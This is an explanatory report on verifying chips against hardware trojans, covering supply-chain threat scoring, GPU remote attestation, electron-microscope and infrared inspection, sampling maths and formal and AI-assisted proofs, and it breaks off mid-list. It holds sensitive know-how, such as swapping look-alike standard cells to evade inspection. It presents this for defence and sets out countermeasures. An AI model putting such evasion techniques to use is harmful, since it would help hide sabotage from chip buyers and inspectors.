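# Making hardware verification cheaper and more transparent: who could demand assurance and who could provide it

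## What is being checked when a chip is verified, and who relies on the answer?

Chip verification means checking that a chip's design does what its maker claims and that the manufactured chip matches the design. Engineers often use the word only for testing a design before manufacture, but anyone who has to trust a chip also needs to know about the finished chip. A modern processor has billions of transistors in a sealed package, and almost nobody who depends on one has the design files, equipment or money to inspect it. They rely on the claims of the vendor, the company that designs and sells the chip and often has another firm make it. Verification offers them assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim about a chip, based on evidence that someone has checked. The relying party is whoever acts on the claim, and could be a company buying processors, a tenant renting them in someone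 else's data centre, a regulator, or a government enforcing a treaty.

The checks look for honest mistakes and deliberate sabotage. Sabotage in the circuits is usually called a hardware trojan. In *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study for the German government's cybersecurity research agency, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) define it as a malicious, intentional and stealthy modification of a chip. A trojan typically has a trigger, such as a radio signal, a rare input or a count of clock cycles, and a payload that does the damage, which might be leaking a secret key or stopping the chip from working. As of January 2023, they wrote, nobody had confirmed a trojan "in the wild", although researchers had built working ones in silicon. They also doubted that a company finding one would announce it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that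 there are none.

### One chip, from code to data centre

A chip starts as register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves through the chip and what logic acts on it. The vendor's engineers write some of this code and buy the rest as ready-made blocks from other firms. An employee, a block supplier or the maker of a design tool could insert a trojan at this stage. A colleague reviewing the code might notice the trojan, but vendors rarely let customers read the code.

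Design software then turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A malicious tool or an infected library of standard gates could add malicious logic during this conversion. Vendors have a good defence against this. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs, describes how they routinely run a formal equivalence check, which proves mathematically that the netlist and the RTL do the same thing. The check catches changes made during the conversion, but it misses a trojan that was already in the RTL, because the netlist reproduces it.

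The next step assigns every gate a position and every wire a route. The result is the layout file, a layered drawing, usually in GDSII format. Drawing it requires the foundry's process design kit, the confidential set of building blocks and rules for one factory process. Vendors under time pressure often hand this work to an outside design house, whose staff then have the whole design in editable form. A vendor that kept its own netlist can compare the returned drawing with it.

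Sisejkovic and colleagues tried to score how attractive each of these positions is to an attacker. They define effort as κ/τ and impact as τ·δ, where κ is the difficulty of understanding the design, from 1 for RTL to 5 for a finished device; τ is 1 in a trusted workplace and 2 in an untrusted one; and δ is 1 without direct access to the design and 2 with it. An outside design house working on RTL scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, the best combination for an attacker. A foundry working from the layout scores 1.5 and 4, and a rogue employee of the vendor editing RTL scores 1 and 2. These scores are judgements, not measurements, and the rogue employee's depend on the study's assumption that the vendor is honest, which a customer has no reason to accept. Setting τ to 2 for the vendor gives its engineers the same scores as the outside design house.

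*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards agency NIST and the University of Maryland, reached a similar ranking without that assumption. It rates the threat of trojans at 10 when the designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 when only the manufacturer is not involved, and 6 when only the designer is not involved. Only the order of these scores is meaningful, not the size of the gaps. The reason given is that a designer knows which inputs are rare enough to hide a trigger behind, while a manufacturer has to fit extra circuitry into someone else's design.

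The foundry prints the drawing layer by layer. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) describes the obstacles a dishonest foundry would face. To add a trojan, it must find enough empty space for the extra circuitry or make space by moving existing circuits. Moving them can upset the chip's timing, break manufacturing rules or delay an order that normally takes about three months, and any of these could reveal the trojan. A foundry could also alter the chemical doping of transistors already in the drawing, which takes no extra space. The vendor is best placed to notice tampering because it holds the layout file. It can test the chips or inspect a few destructively by stripping off the layers and photographing them.

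Packaging and testing come next. An assembly plant can no longer redesign the silicon, but it could hide an antenna in the package. A careless or corrupt tester could pass bad chips, which is why Rekhi and colleagues call testing a security-critical stage. Even an honest tester can miss a trojan if its trigger is too rare to occur during testing.

The chip also acquires a secret key during this process. The key is held in the root of trust, a small part of the chip that also checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs when the chip starts. *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes two ways to create the key. The chip can generate its own from electrical noise or tiny irregularities in manufacture, or a machine outside the chip can generate the key and write it in. Whoever runs that machine can keep a copy, and perhaps nobody would ever notice, because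 copying the key need not leave a mark on the chip. Flashbots considers such copying, and dishonesty at the service that later vouches for the key, more obvious weaknesses than trojans. As many as ten parties may handle a chip between the foundry and the buyer, and any of them might try to read an unprotected key or swap the chip for another.

Once the chip is in a data centre, remote attestation begins. The chip sends a distant party a signed report of what hardware and firmware are running. The common vocabulary for this process comes from *RFC 9334*, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. In that vocabulary, an attester produces the evidence, a verifier appraises it, and a relying party acts on the result.

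NVIDIA's H100, a processor widely used for AI, shows the steps. According to Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, the process runs as follows:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the chip during manufacture. At start-up the chip derives a second key from it, for signing reports.
2. The verifier, a program in the tenant's protected part of the machine, collects a chain of five certificates leading from the chip up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It swaps in its own copy of the root, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied it.
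3. It asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
4. It reads the signed report, which holds 64 records. Each contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of some component such as a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. It compares the hashes with a list of approved values, which also comes from NVIDIA.

A tenant can have someone else do the checking, but can't easily avoid relying on NVIDIA. NVIDIA runs a cloud service that does the comparison and signs the result. Intel's verifier covers Intel's side of the machine but relies on NVIDIA's service and reference values for the GPU.

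### Four separate questions

People say a chip is "verified" when they mean quite different things.

| Question | What would answer it | What a valid attestation contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the design free of flaws and hidden functions? | Review of the RTL, or mathematical proof about it | Nothing |
| Does the silicon match the design? | Comparison of physical chips with the layout file | Nothing |
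| Is this unit genuine and untampered? | A signature from a key that only this chip holds | An answer, if the key is secret and the circuits guarding it work |
| Is it running the declared firmware? | Signed measurements that match reference values | An answer, if the circuits that measure and sign are sound |

The conditions in the right-hand column matter because the chip measures itself. A trojan in the measuring circuit could, on some trigger, return the approved hash while different firmware runs. The attestation would still pass because the signature and certificates would be valid and the hash would match. A trojan could also leak the signing key, allowing someone to produce reports that pass verification from a machine with no protection. IETF engineers account for this limit by defining a root of trust as a component about which the device generates no evidence, so someone, normally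 the manufacturer, has to vouch for it.

Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, breaks the same dependence into six assumptions behind today's secure processors. Users assume that the design is secure and that the factory followed it. They assume that nobody learned the root key during manufacture and that nobody can cheaply extract it afterwards. They also assume that computations do not leak secrets through side channels such as power consumption, and that nobody can forge an attestation. An attestation cannot establish any of these assumptions, because it can be trusted only if they hold.

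Even "untampered" has a limited meaning. The H100's security model excludes attackers who open the package and probe the connections inside, on the grounds that this is impractical. That may be reasonable for a cloud tenant worried about a dishonest administrator, but it is less reasonable for a government worried about tampering by another government.

Industry descriptions often conflate these questions. NVIDIA describes attestation as independent confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". "Authentic" and "unmodified" roughly fit what the H100 procedure checks. "Operating as intended" holds only if the design and the silicon are sound, and "independent" is an overstatement when the vendor supplies the certificates and the approved values. In *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the semiconductor trade association SEMI, a speaker from the chip maker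 AMD goes further and credits cryptographic identity with preventing trojan insertion. Signatures would expose a substituted chip or a design file edited after signing, but not a trojan that the designer inserted before signing or one that a foundry added to the silicon without changing the file.

Outsiders are far from being able to answer the design question for themselves. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, studied the H100's security by intercepting traffic between its parts and reading NVIDIA's patents, because most of the relevant components are closed. They could not determine which of two internal processors generates the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk pointed to one and the patents to the other. They thought the difference was harmless, since users have to trust both processors anyway.

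### Claims about the chip and claims about its use

So far, most of the suspicion has come from buyers who distrust vendors. A claim about the chip is a claim that it was designed and manufactured as stated and has no hidden functions. The vendor is the prover, who must show that the claim is true, and the owner is the verifier.

Governments have become interested in a different kind of claim, about where a chip is or what it computes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) collects proposals for verifying such claims. Chip owners might show export officials that their chips have not gone to a forbidden country, or show an auditor how much computation they used to train a model and how many chips they connected. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could restrain advanced AI, argues that a state wanting to limit training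 without banning the use of safe models would need hardware that can distinguish training from use. It says existing mechanisms have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by states.

For a claim about how a chip is used, the owner becomes the prover, and the verifier is a state or a treaty partner. The technique may be identical to the one a buyer uses to check that a delivered chip is genuine, with the same root of trust signing the same sort of report. But the buyer needs the secret key kept from counterfeiters, while a state checking the chip's location needs it kept from the buyer, who has the chip in hand and may have strong reasons to fake the answer. The H100 procedure is already somewhat similar, since it lets a tenant check the machine of a cloud operator whom the tenant does not trust.

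Whether an owner should welcome such a mechanism therefore depends on who wants the chip verified. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) counts it as an advantage that tamper-resistant governance modules would constrain whoever deploys the chip, wherever it ends up. O'Gara and colleagues warn of government surveillance and note that vendors could use similar functions to enforce their own terms of sale, for instance to stop customers from training AI on cheaper gaming chips. Bellemare quotes the writer Cory Doctorow on the owner's worry about sealed security processors: "So what happens if the cop-chip is turned on us?"

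Verifying how a chip is used depends on verifying the chip itself, and both the state and the owner need that assurance. The state needs to know that the module reports truthfully, particularly if the owner's own country made the chip, and the owner needs to know that the module does only what the parties agreed. Measuring from outside the chip partly avoids this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps record hashes of the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the underlying data and check it against the hashes. The auditor then doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own report, though both sides still have to trust the taps.

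### Who takes what on trust

Four groups could gain or lose power if this changes. Vendors trust their foundry to manufacture the design they sent, and they trust the suppliers of their tools and ready-made blocks. Much of the research on trojans takes their position, assuming that the vendor is honest and the foundry might not be. Customers trust the vendor for the design, the silicon and the firmware's reference values, and they also trust a foundry they did not choose. Auditors, including the evaluation laboratories that test products against published security standards, can inspect chips more closely. But if the vendor picks the files and samples, auditors trust that the chips on sale are the same. States are in the customer's position when they buy chips. When they regulate them, they trust either the owner's declarations or a report from the chip, which means trusting a vendor who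 may answer to a rival government. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique gives enough protection and see a role for neutral third-party verification authorities.

### Cheaper is not the same as more transparent

A check is more transparent when more people can see its result and the grounds for it. Checks can become cheaper without becoming more transparent, and vice versa. If a vendor learned to photograph the inside of its chips at a tenth of today's cost, inspected a sample from every batch and kept the results private, it would be in a much stronger position with the foundry. But its customers would know no more than before, and the vendor would have a commercial reason to stay silent about any problem it found.

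If a government paid the full present price for one inspection of a chip and published the results, every buyer of that model would benefit, at least for chips from the inspected batch. How much they benefited would depend on what was published. If it was only a "pass", buyers would have to trust the inspector instead of the vendor. Publishing the images and methods would let a second inspector look for what the first one missed. Cost would still matter, because a second inspection would happen only if somebody other than the first inspector could afford it.

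## How much can physical inspection find, and what does it cost?

The most direct way to check whether a chip matches its design is to take it apart and photograph its circuits. Few complete accounts of this are public. The fullest, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), describes inspections of four chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) generations of manufacturing. Each number is roughly the size of the smallest structure the factory could reliably make. The most advanced factories now call their process 2 nm, so even the 28 nm chip is old technology by the standards of AI hardware.

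### From a sealed chip to a list of suspects

A chip's logic is built from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple job, such as inverting a signal. A cell library holds a few hundred types, and a design repeats them hundreds of thousands of times. The cells lie at the bottom of the chip, beneath the layers of wiring that connect them, so the team worked from the back. A computer-controlled mill cut into the underside, choline hydroxide etched away the remaining silicon, and a scanning electron microscope photographed the exposed cells.

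Each photograph covers a tiny area. The 65 nm chip took 4,225 of them, which software stitched into one large image. The team then had to line this image up with the layout file. Stitching errors had distorted the image into a slight trapezoid, so a program corrected its shape before cutting out each cell and comparing it with the file.

The comparison used two tests. Filler cells occupy gaps in a layout and do no logic. Where the file showed a filler, the program looked for vias, the vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. Vias there meant that someone had put working logic in place of the filler. Everywhere else, the program compared each cell with a reference picture of the type named in the file and flagged any that differed.

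Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes how a team practised finding tampering without any tampered chips. Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctorate, altered the design files instead of the chips. This creates the same mismatch between file and chip as real tampering would, and the inspectors did not know what he had changed or where. His changes simulated four added cells and six replaced cells on each chip, for a total of 40 changes among 3.41 million cells across the four chips.

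| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells compared | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Hours of microscope time | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computing | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Changes found, out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, including all 16 added cells. The three they missed were among the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. There were few false alarms relative to the 3.41 million cells, but a person has to look at each one. Some came from debris or dust, which affected 161 cells across the four chips. At 28 nm, a single hair can hide a whole row. The team expected better results with a clean room and a microscope designed for photographing chips.

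Images like these miss some kinds of tampering. They show only the bottom of the chip, so they would not reveal a change confined to the wiring above. A change to a transistor's doping would be just as hard to see, because it doesn't alter the transistor's shape. The method also needs the layout file, which vendors rarely release. Without it, an inspector can compare the chip with a "golden" one that is supposed to be clean. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) takes this approach. The comparison would expose a chip that differs from the golden one, but not a trojan that the foundry had put in every chip, because the golden one would have it too.

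### Cells that look the same

Puschner and colleagues published their images, design files and code, so a second team could look for what the first had missed. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, without doing any microscopy of their own. Their check was not fully independent, because three of the six authors had worked on the first study. It was cheap, though. The 28 nm chip took about a day of computing on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review.

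They wanted to know whether the misses came from poor photographs or from the cells themselves. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed the noise in individual photographs and left a map of that type's vias. They then compared the maps of every pair of types with the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of the two cells' vias that line up, so a score of 1 means that the patterns are identical. If the two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 match, the score is 0.75.

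The maps also gave Dorschel and colleagues a better way to detect replaced cells. The first study flagged a cell if it didn't look enough like its declared type, whereas they flagged it if it looked more like another type. Noise is less of a problem with this method because a stray dot lowers the match with every type. The method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed. False alarms over replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. They rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm because the program mistook bright flaws in the photographs for vias. The older picture matching works better on such images, and the team recommends using both methods.

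The method found all 24 replacements, but the first study had made them at random, and the method could miss others. A knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that are hard to tell apart, and every library has some. At 28 nm, five pairs of cells with different functions had identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each. The 65 nm library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of the look-alike pairs have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. When the team simulated swaps between cells with identical patterns, its method missed most of them. Sharper photographs of the same kind would not help, because the vias are in the same places. Other microscope techniques can show differences in doping and might distinguish some of these pairs, but the team expects them to be costly and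 difficult to apply across a whole chip.

Working only in design files, Dorschel and colleagues showed that a handful of such swaps could disable the access controls of a small processor. They also found that designers can defend against this by keeping both members of each look-alike pair out of sensitive designs, which at 28 nm means avoiding nine types of cell. Redesigning the processor without them increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%, and worsened its timing by 0.047%. The foundry could still use the nine types for tampering, but they would no longer resemble anything that belonged in the design, so an inspector could spot them.

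This analysis is needed only once for each library, and a vendor that has the via positions in the process design kit can do it without opening a chip. Foundries could also ensure that no two cell types in a library share a pattern. A customer can do neither, and would have to ask the vendor whether it had avoided the look-alikes. The need may be growing, since the average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm. The team predicts that cells will become still harder to tell apart in newer processes, but this extrapolates from four libraries, only one of them as fine as 28 nm.

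Packing a layout tightly to leave no room for trojans makes them harder to insert, but it may not let vendors skip inspection. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, tested this defense in a contest using a 7 nm process. Four teams with a total of 23 designers tried to harden six layouts, and three attackers tried to insert 36 trojans. Hardening made the attackers' work much more difficult, and many of their attempts broke manufacturing rules, but no team kept every trojan out. The defenders worked an estimated 3,240 hours and the attackers 1,080. The contest used an academic design kit and ended with the layouts, so it did not test how well a microscope would find these trojans in real 7 nm silicon. All of the trojans were added logic, the kind of change that Puschner and colleagues found every time in the older chips they examined.

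### How long would an AI chip take?

The 28 nm chip needed 36 hours of microscope time for 0.962 mm², or about 37 hours per square millimetre. At that rate, a chip the size of NVIDIA's H100, usually given as 814 mm², would take about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years on a single microscope running day and night. A one-square-millimetre root of trust would take about a day and a half.

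The number of false alarms also grows with area. At the first study's rate, the large chip would produce about 300,000. At the rate Dorschel and colleagues achieved for replaced cells, it would still produce about 77,000, which would take a person about 1,300 hours to check at a minute each.

The estimate is very rough. The 40 nm chip took 50 hours per square millimetre, longer than the finer 28 nm chip, which suggests that the choice of settings matters a lot. The University of Florida lecture lists imaging times for a 130 nm chip 1.5 mm across. They range from about two minutes to almost 31 days, depending on the magnification, the number of pixels and how long the beam rests on each one. Industrial microscopes designed for chips should be faster than the equipment in this study, but AI chips have much finer features than 28 nm. If features half as wide require images twice as sharp, each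 square millimetre needs four times as many pixels.

Thirty microscopes could shorten the wait for the large chip to about six weeks if each photographed a different region on a different chip from the same batch. Flashbots puts the price of an advanced electron microscope at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the equipment alone would cost millions, but the cost per chip sold could still be small for a popular model. Most customers could not pay for this alone, but a large vendor or a government could.

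Inspecting only the root of trust is far cheaper, and it covers the part that attestation depends on most. But it would miss a trojan elsewhere on the chip, which could still leak a customer's data or corrupt a calculation.

### How many chips does an inspector have to open?

Physical inspection destroys the chip, so customers receive only uninspected chips, and confidence in those has to come from inspecting a sample of the others.

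Suppose that a batch contains N chips, that someone has altered a of them, and that an inspector picks t at random. Any particular altered chip escapes the sample with probability 1 − t/N. The inspector misses the tampering only if all the altered chips escape, which happens with probability of about (1 − t/N)^a. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

1 − (1 − t/N)^a

This approximation works well when the altered chips are a small share of the batch. In a batch of 100,000 chips with 50 altered ones, a 99% chance of detection requires t/N to be about 0.088, so the inspector would have to destroy about 8,800 chips.

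If altered chips are common, it is easier to start from the chips the inspector picks. Each is clean with probability 1 − a/N, so in a large batch the chance that all t are clean is about (1 − a/N)^t. If 1% of a very large batch is altered, 459 inspections give a 99% chance of detection, and an even larger batch doesn't require more. If every chip is altered, one inspection can be enough.

The amount of inspection needed depends heavily on how the attacker works. A foundry prints chips through masks, a kind of stencil made from the layout file. A change to the file or the masks goes into every chip printed from them, so one thorough inspection could expose it. An attacker who wants only 50 altered chips needs a separate production run, or a way of swapping chips later, but is far harder to catch. Inspecting a one-square-millimetre root of trust on each of 8,800 chips would take about 330,000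 microscope hours, or 38 years on one machine. Inspecting 8,800 large AI chips in full would take around 270 million hours, which is impractical.

The sampling formula holds even when an attacker deliberately chooses where in the batch to place altered chips, as long as the inspector picks chips at random and the attacker cannot predict the picks. Metzger (2008), in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, objected that sampling theory expects faults to occur at random, whereas an opponent places them deliberately. Metzger was replying to a mailing-list participant who guessed that testing 5% of chips would give enough confidence. That guess is too optimistic if the attacker needs only a few altered chips. Testing 5% would find at least one of 50 altered chips 92% of the time, but would find a single altered chip only 5% of the time.

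The objection is stronger if the attacker can keep altered chips out of the batch, or can add them after the sampling and send them to a chosen customer. Flashbots' *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming* suggests registering every chip in public before a random draw decides which ones to destroy. A second draw would assign the remaining chips to buyers, so that nobody could choose which customer gets a particular chip. Flashbots has also proposed assigning inspectors at random. However, a chip that has been milled open can no longer sign anything to prove its identity, so an inspector who publishes pictures of a trojan may have trouble proving which chip they show, and a manufacturer could be falsely accused.

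All these figures assume that inspection always recognises an altered chip. If it did so only half the time, as in the first study with replaced cells at 28 nm, the inspector in the example would need to open about 17,600 chips instead of 8,800. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent. A miss caused by a speck of dust probably won't recur on the next chip, but if an attacker has swapped a cell for its exact look-alike, the inspector will miss it on every chip, however many are opened. Keeping look-alike cells out of the design could therefore help more than thousands of extra inspections.

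### Inspecting a chip without destroying it

Methods that leave the chip intact avoid the sampling problem, since the buyer can check the actual chip that will be used. So far, these methods reveal much less than destructive ones or need extraordinary equipment.

The cheapest inspection method uses infrared light. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm, where an ordinary camera sensor still has some sensitivity. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes how Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, removed the infrared filter from a consumer camera, lit the back of a chip with infrared lamps and photographed the light reflected by the lowest layer of metal. The signal is about 100 times weaker than in normal photography, but a stronger lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for that. An earlier team had done something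 similar with a laser instrument that cost roughly a million dollars.

IRIS works on a chip that is already soldered to a circuit board if the back of the silicon is exposed, as it is in several common types of package. Huang has since automated the process. His blog post *Automated Stitching of Chip Images* (2024) describes how the machine photographs patches 0.8 mm wide and software joins them. The article *Andrew "bunnie" Huang's IRIS Robot Peers Behind Silicon Chips* quotes him saying it can image whole chips "in a matter of minutes". A chip of 814 mm² would need well over a thousand patches and presumably take longer than the small chips he has shown.

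The weakness of IRIS is its resolution. The sharpest images in Huang's paper have pixels about 1.1 microns across, close to the limit for this wavelength, while a typical logic gate on a 28 nm chip is 0.8 microns tall. IRIS therefore cannot show whether someone has replaced one gate with another, but it can show large structures, such as blocks of memory. This is useful because an attacker could store malicious code in a hidden block of memory, where security software would never look. According to bunnie studios, even the smallest memory blocks are enormous compared with the resolution of an infrared scan. Even with a basic home setup, the owner of a chip with a published design could count the blocks and check that there are no extra ones.

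To catch smaller trojans, Huang proposes combining IRIS with self-tests built into the chip. A trojan can defeat a simple self-test with a little extra circuitry that supplies the right answers. The designer can make the answers harder to fake by having them depend on what the chip has been doing. The more of this history the test uses, the more circuitry the trojan needs, until it is large enough for the camera to detect. Huang roughly calculates that a few bits of history would achieve this at 28 nm. Flashbots points out that a trojan that waits for one particular 64-bit value needs more than 100 gates just to recognise it. At the average density of the 28 nm chip that Puschner and colleagues inspected, 100 gates would cover about 65 square microns, or about 50 of Huang's pixels. On a chip ten times as dense, they would cover only about five. Nobody has yet proved a minimum size for trojans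 that can evade both kinds of check, and Flashbots lists this as an open problem.

IRIS can also conflict with protection against physical attack. Some secure chips have a mesh or coating that reveals tampering, and this would block the view from the back. The owner of a small device could photograph the chip and then cover it with epoxy. This would be of little use to a cloud tenant, who would have to trust the operator that the chip under the epoxy is the one in the photograph.

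X-rays can show far more. One technique, ptychography, can reconstruct the pattern of transistors inside an intact chip, but it needs the intense beam of a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a building. Huang notes that few such machines exist, and that an owner who posts a chip to one has to trust everyone who handles the parcel. Dorschel and colleagues likewise treat access to a synchrotron as the main obstacle. A government could plausibly use ptychography to examine a few important chips, but few other buyers could arrange it.

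Another approach measures a chip's power consumption instead of examining its appearance. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) recorded the power consumption of a small microcontroller as it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on recordings made with clean firmware, then used it to score how unusual new recordings were. Collecting 2,000 recordings took minutes with an inexpensive measuring board, whereas they say X-ray or destructive analysis takes days to weeks per device.

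At a threshold where 1% of clean recordings raised a false alarm, the network flagged 93.2% of recordings from firmware that combined four kinds of tampering. In separate tests of each kind, the network caught nearly every recording when the tampering added a delay or an extra calculation, 53% when the tampering flipped a single bit of the output, and none when the tampering was a hidden command that never ran during the test. The paper describes the 93.2% as the share of tampered devices caught, but every recording came from one microcontroller in one session, and all the tampering was in its firmware. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method could distinguish a trojan in the silicon from ordinary variation between chips.

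If it could, inspectors would need to destroy far fewer chips. Suppose the 93.2% and 1% rates applied to whole chips in the batch of 100,000 with 50 altered ones. Screening would flag about 1,000 clean chips and 47 altered ones. To have a 99% chance of finding an altered chip, an inspector would need to open roughly 100 of the flagged chips, compared with 8,800 chips without screening. If the trojan stayed dormant throughout the test, screening would not help, and the inspector would again need to open 8,800.

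## Can machine-checked proofs and AI make design checking cheaper?

Physical inspection cannot find a trojan that was already in the RTL, because the layout file would contain it too. Finding it requires checking the design itself, which takes computers and expertise but no microscope.

Engineers do much of this checking by simulation. They run the RTL on a computer, feed it inputs, some of them random, and check its behavior. Simulation tests only the inputs it runs. A trojan triggered by one particular 64-bit value would almost certainly stay dormant, since a simulator trying a billion values a second would need 585 years to try them all.

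A formal proof covers every case. An engineer writes a property, a precise statement of what the chip must always or never do. A program translates the design into logic and tries to show that no sequence of inputs can break the property. In one method, induction, the program shows that the property holds when the chip starts, and that if it holds in one clock cycle it also holds in the next, so it holds however long the chip runs. If the property is false, the program can return a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that breaks it. The program doesn't have to guess the 64-bit trigger, because the trigger is written into the logic it analyses.

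Automatic tools often run out of time or memory before reaching an answer because a chip can have so many possible states. A chip with n bits of storage has up to 2ⁿ states, so 300 bits can give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. *Rtl2lean* (2026), which describes a tool for proving properties of RTL, contrasts these automatic tools with proof assistants such as Lean and Coq (now called Rocq), which can handle arbitrary inputs and run lengths but need somebody to supply intermediate steps specific to each design.

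The equivalence check that vendors run on the netlist is a narrower kind of proof. It uses the RTL as the specification, so nobody has to write properties. The tool typically pairs the storage elements in the RTL with those in the netlist. It then uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to look for any input that would make a pair differ. For example, if the RTL specifies "x and y" and the netlist computes "not (not-x or not-y)", the two agree for all four combinations of x and y, so the solver finds no such input.

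### A locked debug port

Many chips have a debug port, through which engineers can read the chip's internal state. Suppose that a chip holds a secret key, which the port must not reveal until someone unlocks the port with a separate password. Proving that the output of a locked port never equals the key would not be enough, because a trojan could send the key with every bit flipped, or one bit at a time.

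A better property compares two copies of the chip that differ only in their keys, k and k′. Both receive the same inputs x, and nobody has yet unlocked either of them. At every clock cycle t, the property requires that

output(k, x, t) = output(k′, x, t)

If the output is the same whatever the key is, it cannot carry information about the key. A proof of this covers every pair of keys, every sequence of inputs and every moment before the first unlocking, so it would rule out leaks through a forgotten test mode as well as through a trojan with a secret trigger.

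A proof of this property would not show that the password is hard to get. If the designer had given every chip the same password and someone had published it, the property would still hold. The proof also would not cover what happens after an engineer unlocks the port and locks it again, when a copy of the key might remain in some register. The key could also leak by another route, such as the memory bus or the time that calculations take. *Towards Verifying Correctness and Timing Properties for Out-of-Order Machines* (Nwabueze, 2026) treats security against timing attacks as something that engineers have to specify and prove separately.

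Proofs also rest on assumptions. For example, a proof may assume a steady power supply, which an attacker with physical access to the chip can disrupt. If the assumptions contradict each other, every property passes, because there are no cases left to check. Engineers can close most of these gaps with further properties and checks, but they have to identify each gap first.

### What proofs cost before AI, and what they cost now

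The usual example of how much work machine-checked proofs used to take is seL4, a small operating system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives figures of 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. That is about half a working day per line of code.

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that if a model writes nonsense, the proof checker will reject it and the model has to try again. People need to trust only the checker, which is a small program.

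Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) shows how far this has gone for software. The AI company and Theorem, a formal methods firm, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random data to try to make it crash, and automatically converted them into formal statements that no input causes a crash. Claude then proved these statements for the compiled code. It wrote 180 million lines of proofs, according to the headline of Smith (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

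The proofs show that the libraries do not crash under specified conditions, which is narrower than showing that they are secure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the code and inputs under 64 MB. They also assume a simplified model of Linux on a processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), adds that the proofs exclude abnormal behaviour by real hardware. The project therefore assumes that the chip works correctly, and a trojan in the processor could undermine any of the guarantees. Proving that code does not crash is also much weaker than proving that it does what its specification requires, as was done for the seL4 kernel,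 so the costs are not directly comparable.

Google researchers have since proved stronger properties, again of software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove that the code behind the messaging app Signal meets its security guarantees. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules. A sceptic has to read those 26,000 lines, but the proof checker can verify the rest.

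### Results on chip designs

For chips, much of the recent work has gone into getting AI to write the properties. Tashdid, Tasnia and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, a paper from the University of Central Florida and Intel, describe a system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that works as follows:

1. It starts from a database of threat models, one for each hardware flaw in a public catalogue called the Common Weakness Enumeration. Each describes the attacker, what needs protecting and how the attacker could reach it. GPT-5 drafted most of these from examples that people had written and checked.
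2. It reads a chip's RTL, lists what needs protecting, such as keys and lock registers, and selects the weaknesses that could affect each item.
3. It writes properties using the design documents, a structural map of the code and its own summary of the code.
4. JasperGold, a commercial proof tool, tries to prove each property. The system makes up to three attempts per bug before referring the case to a person.

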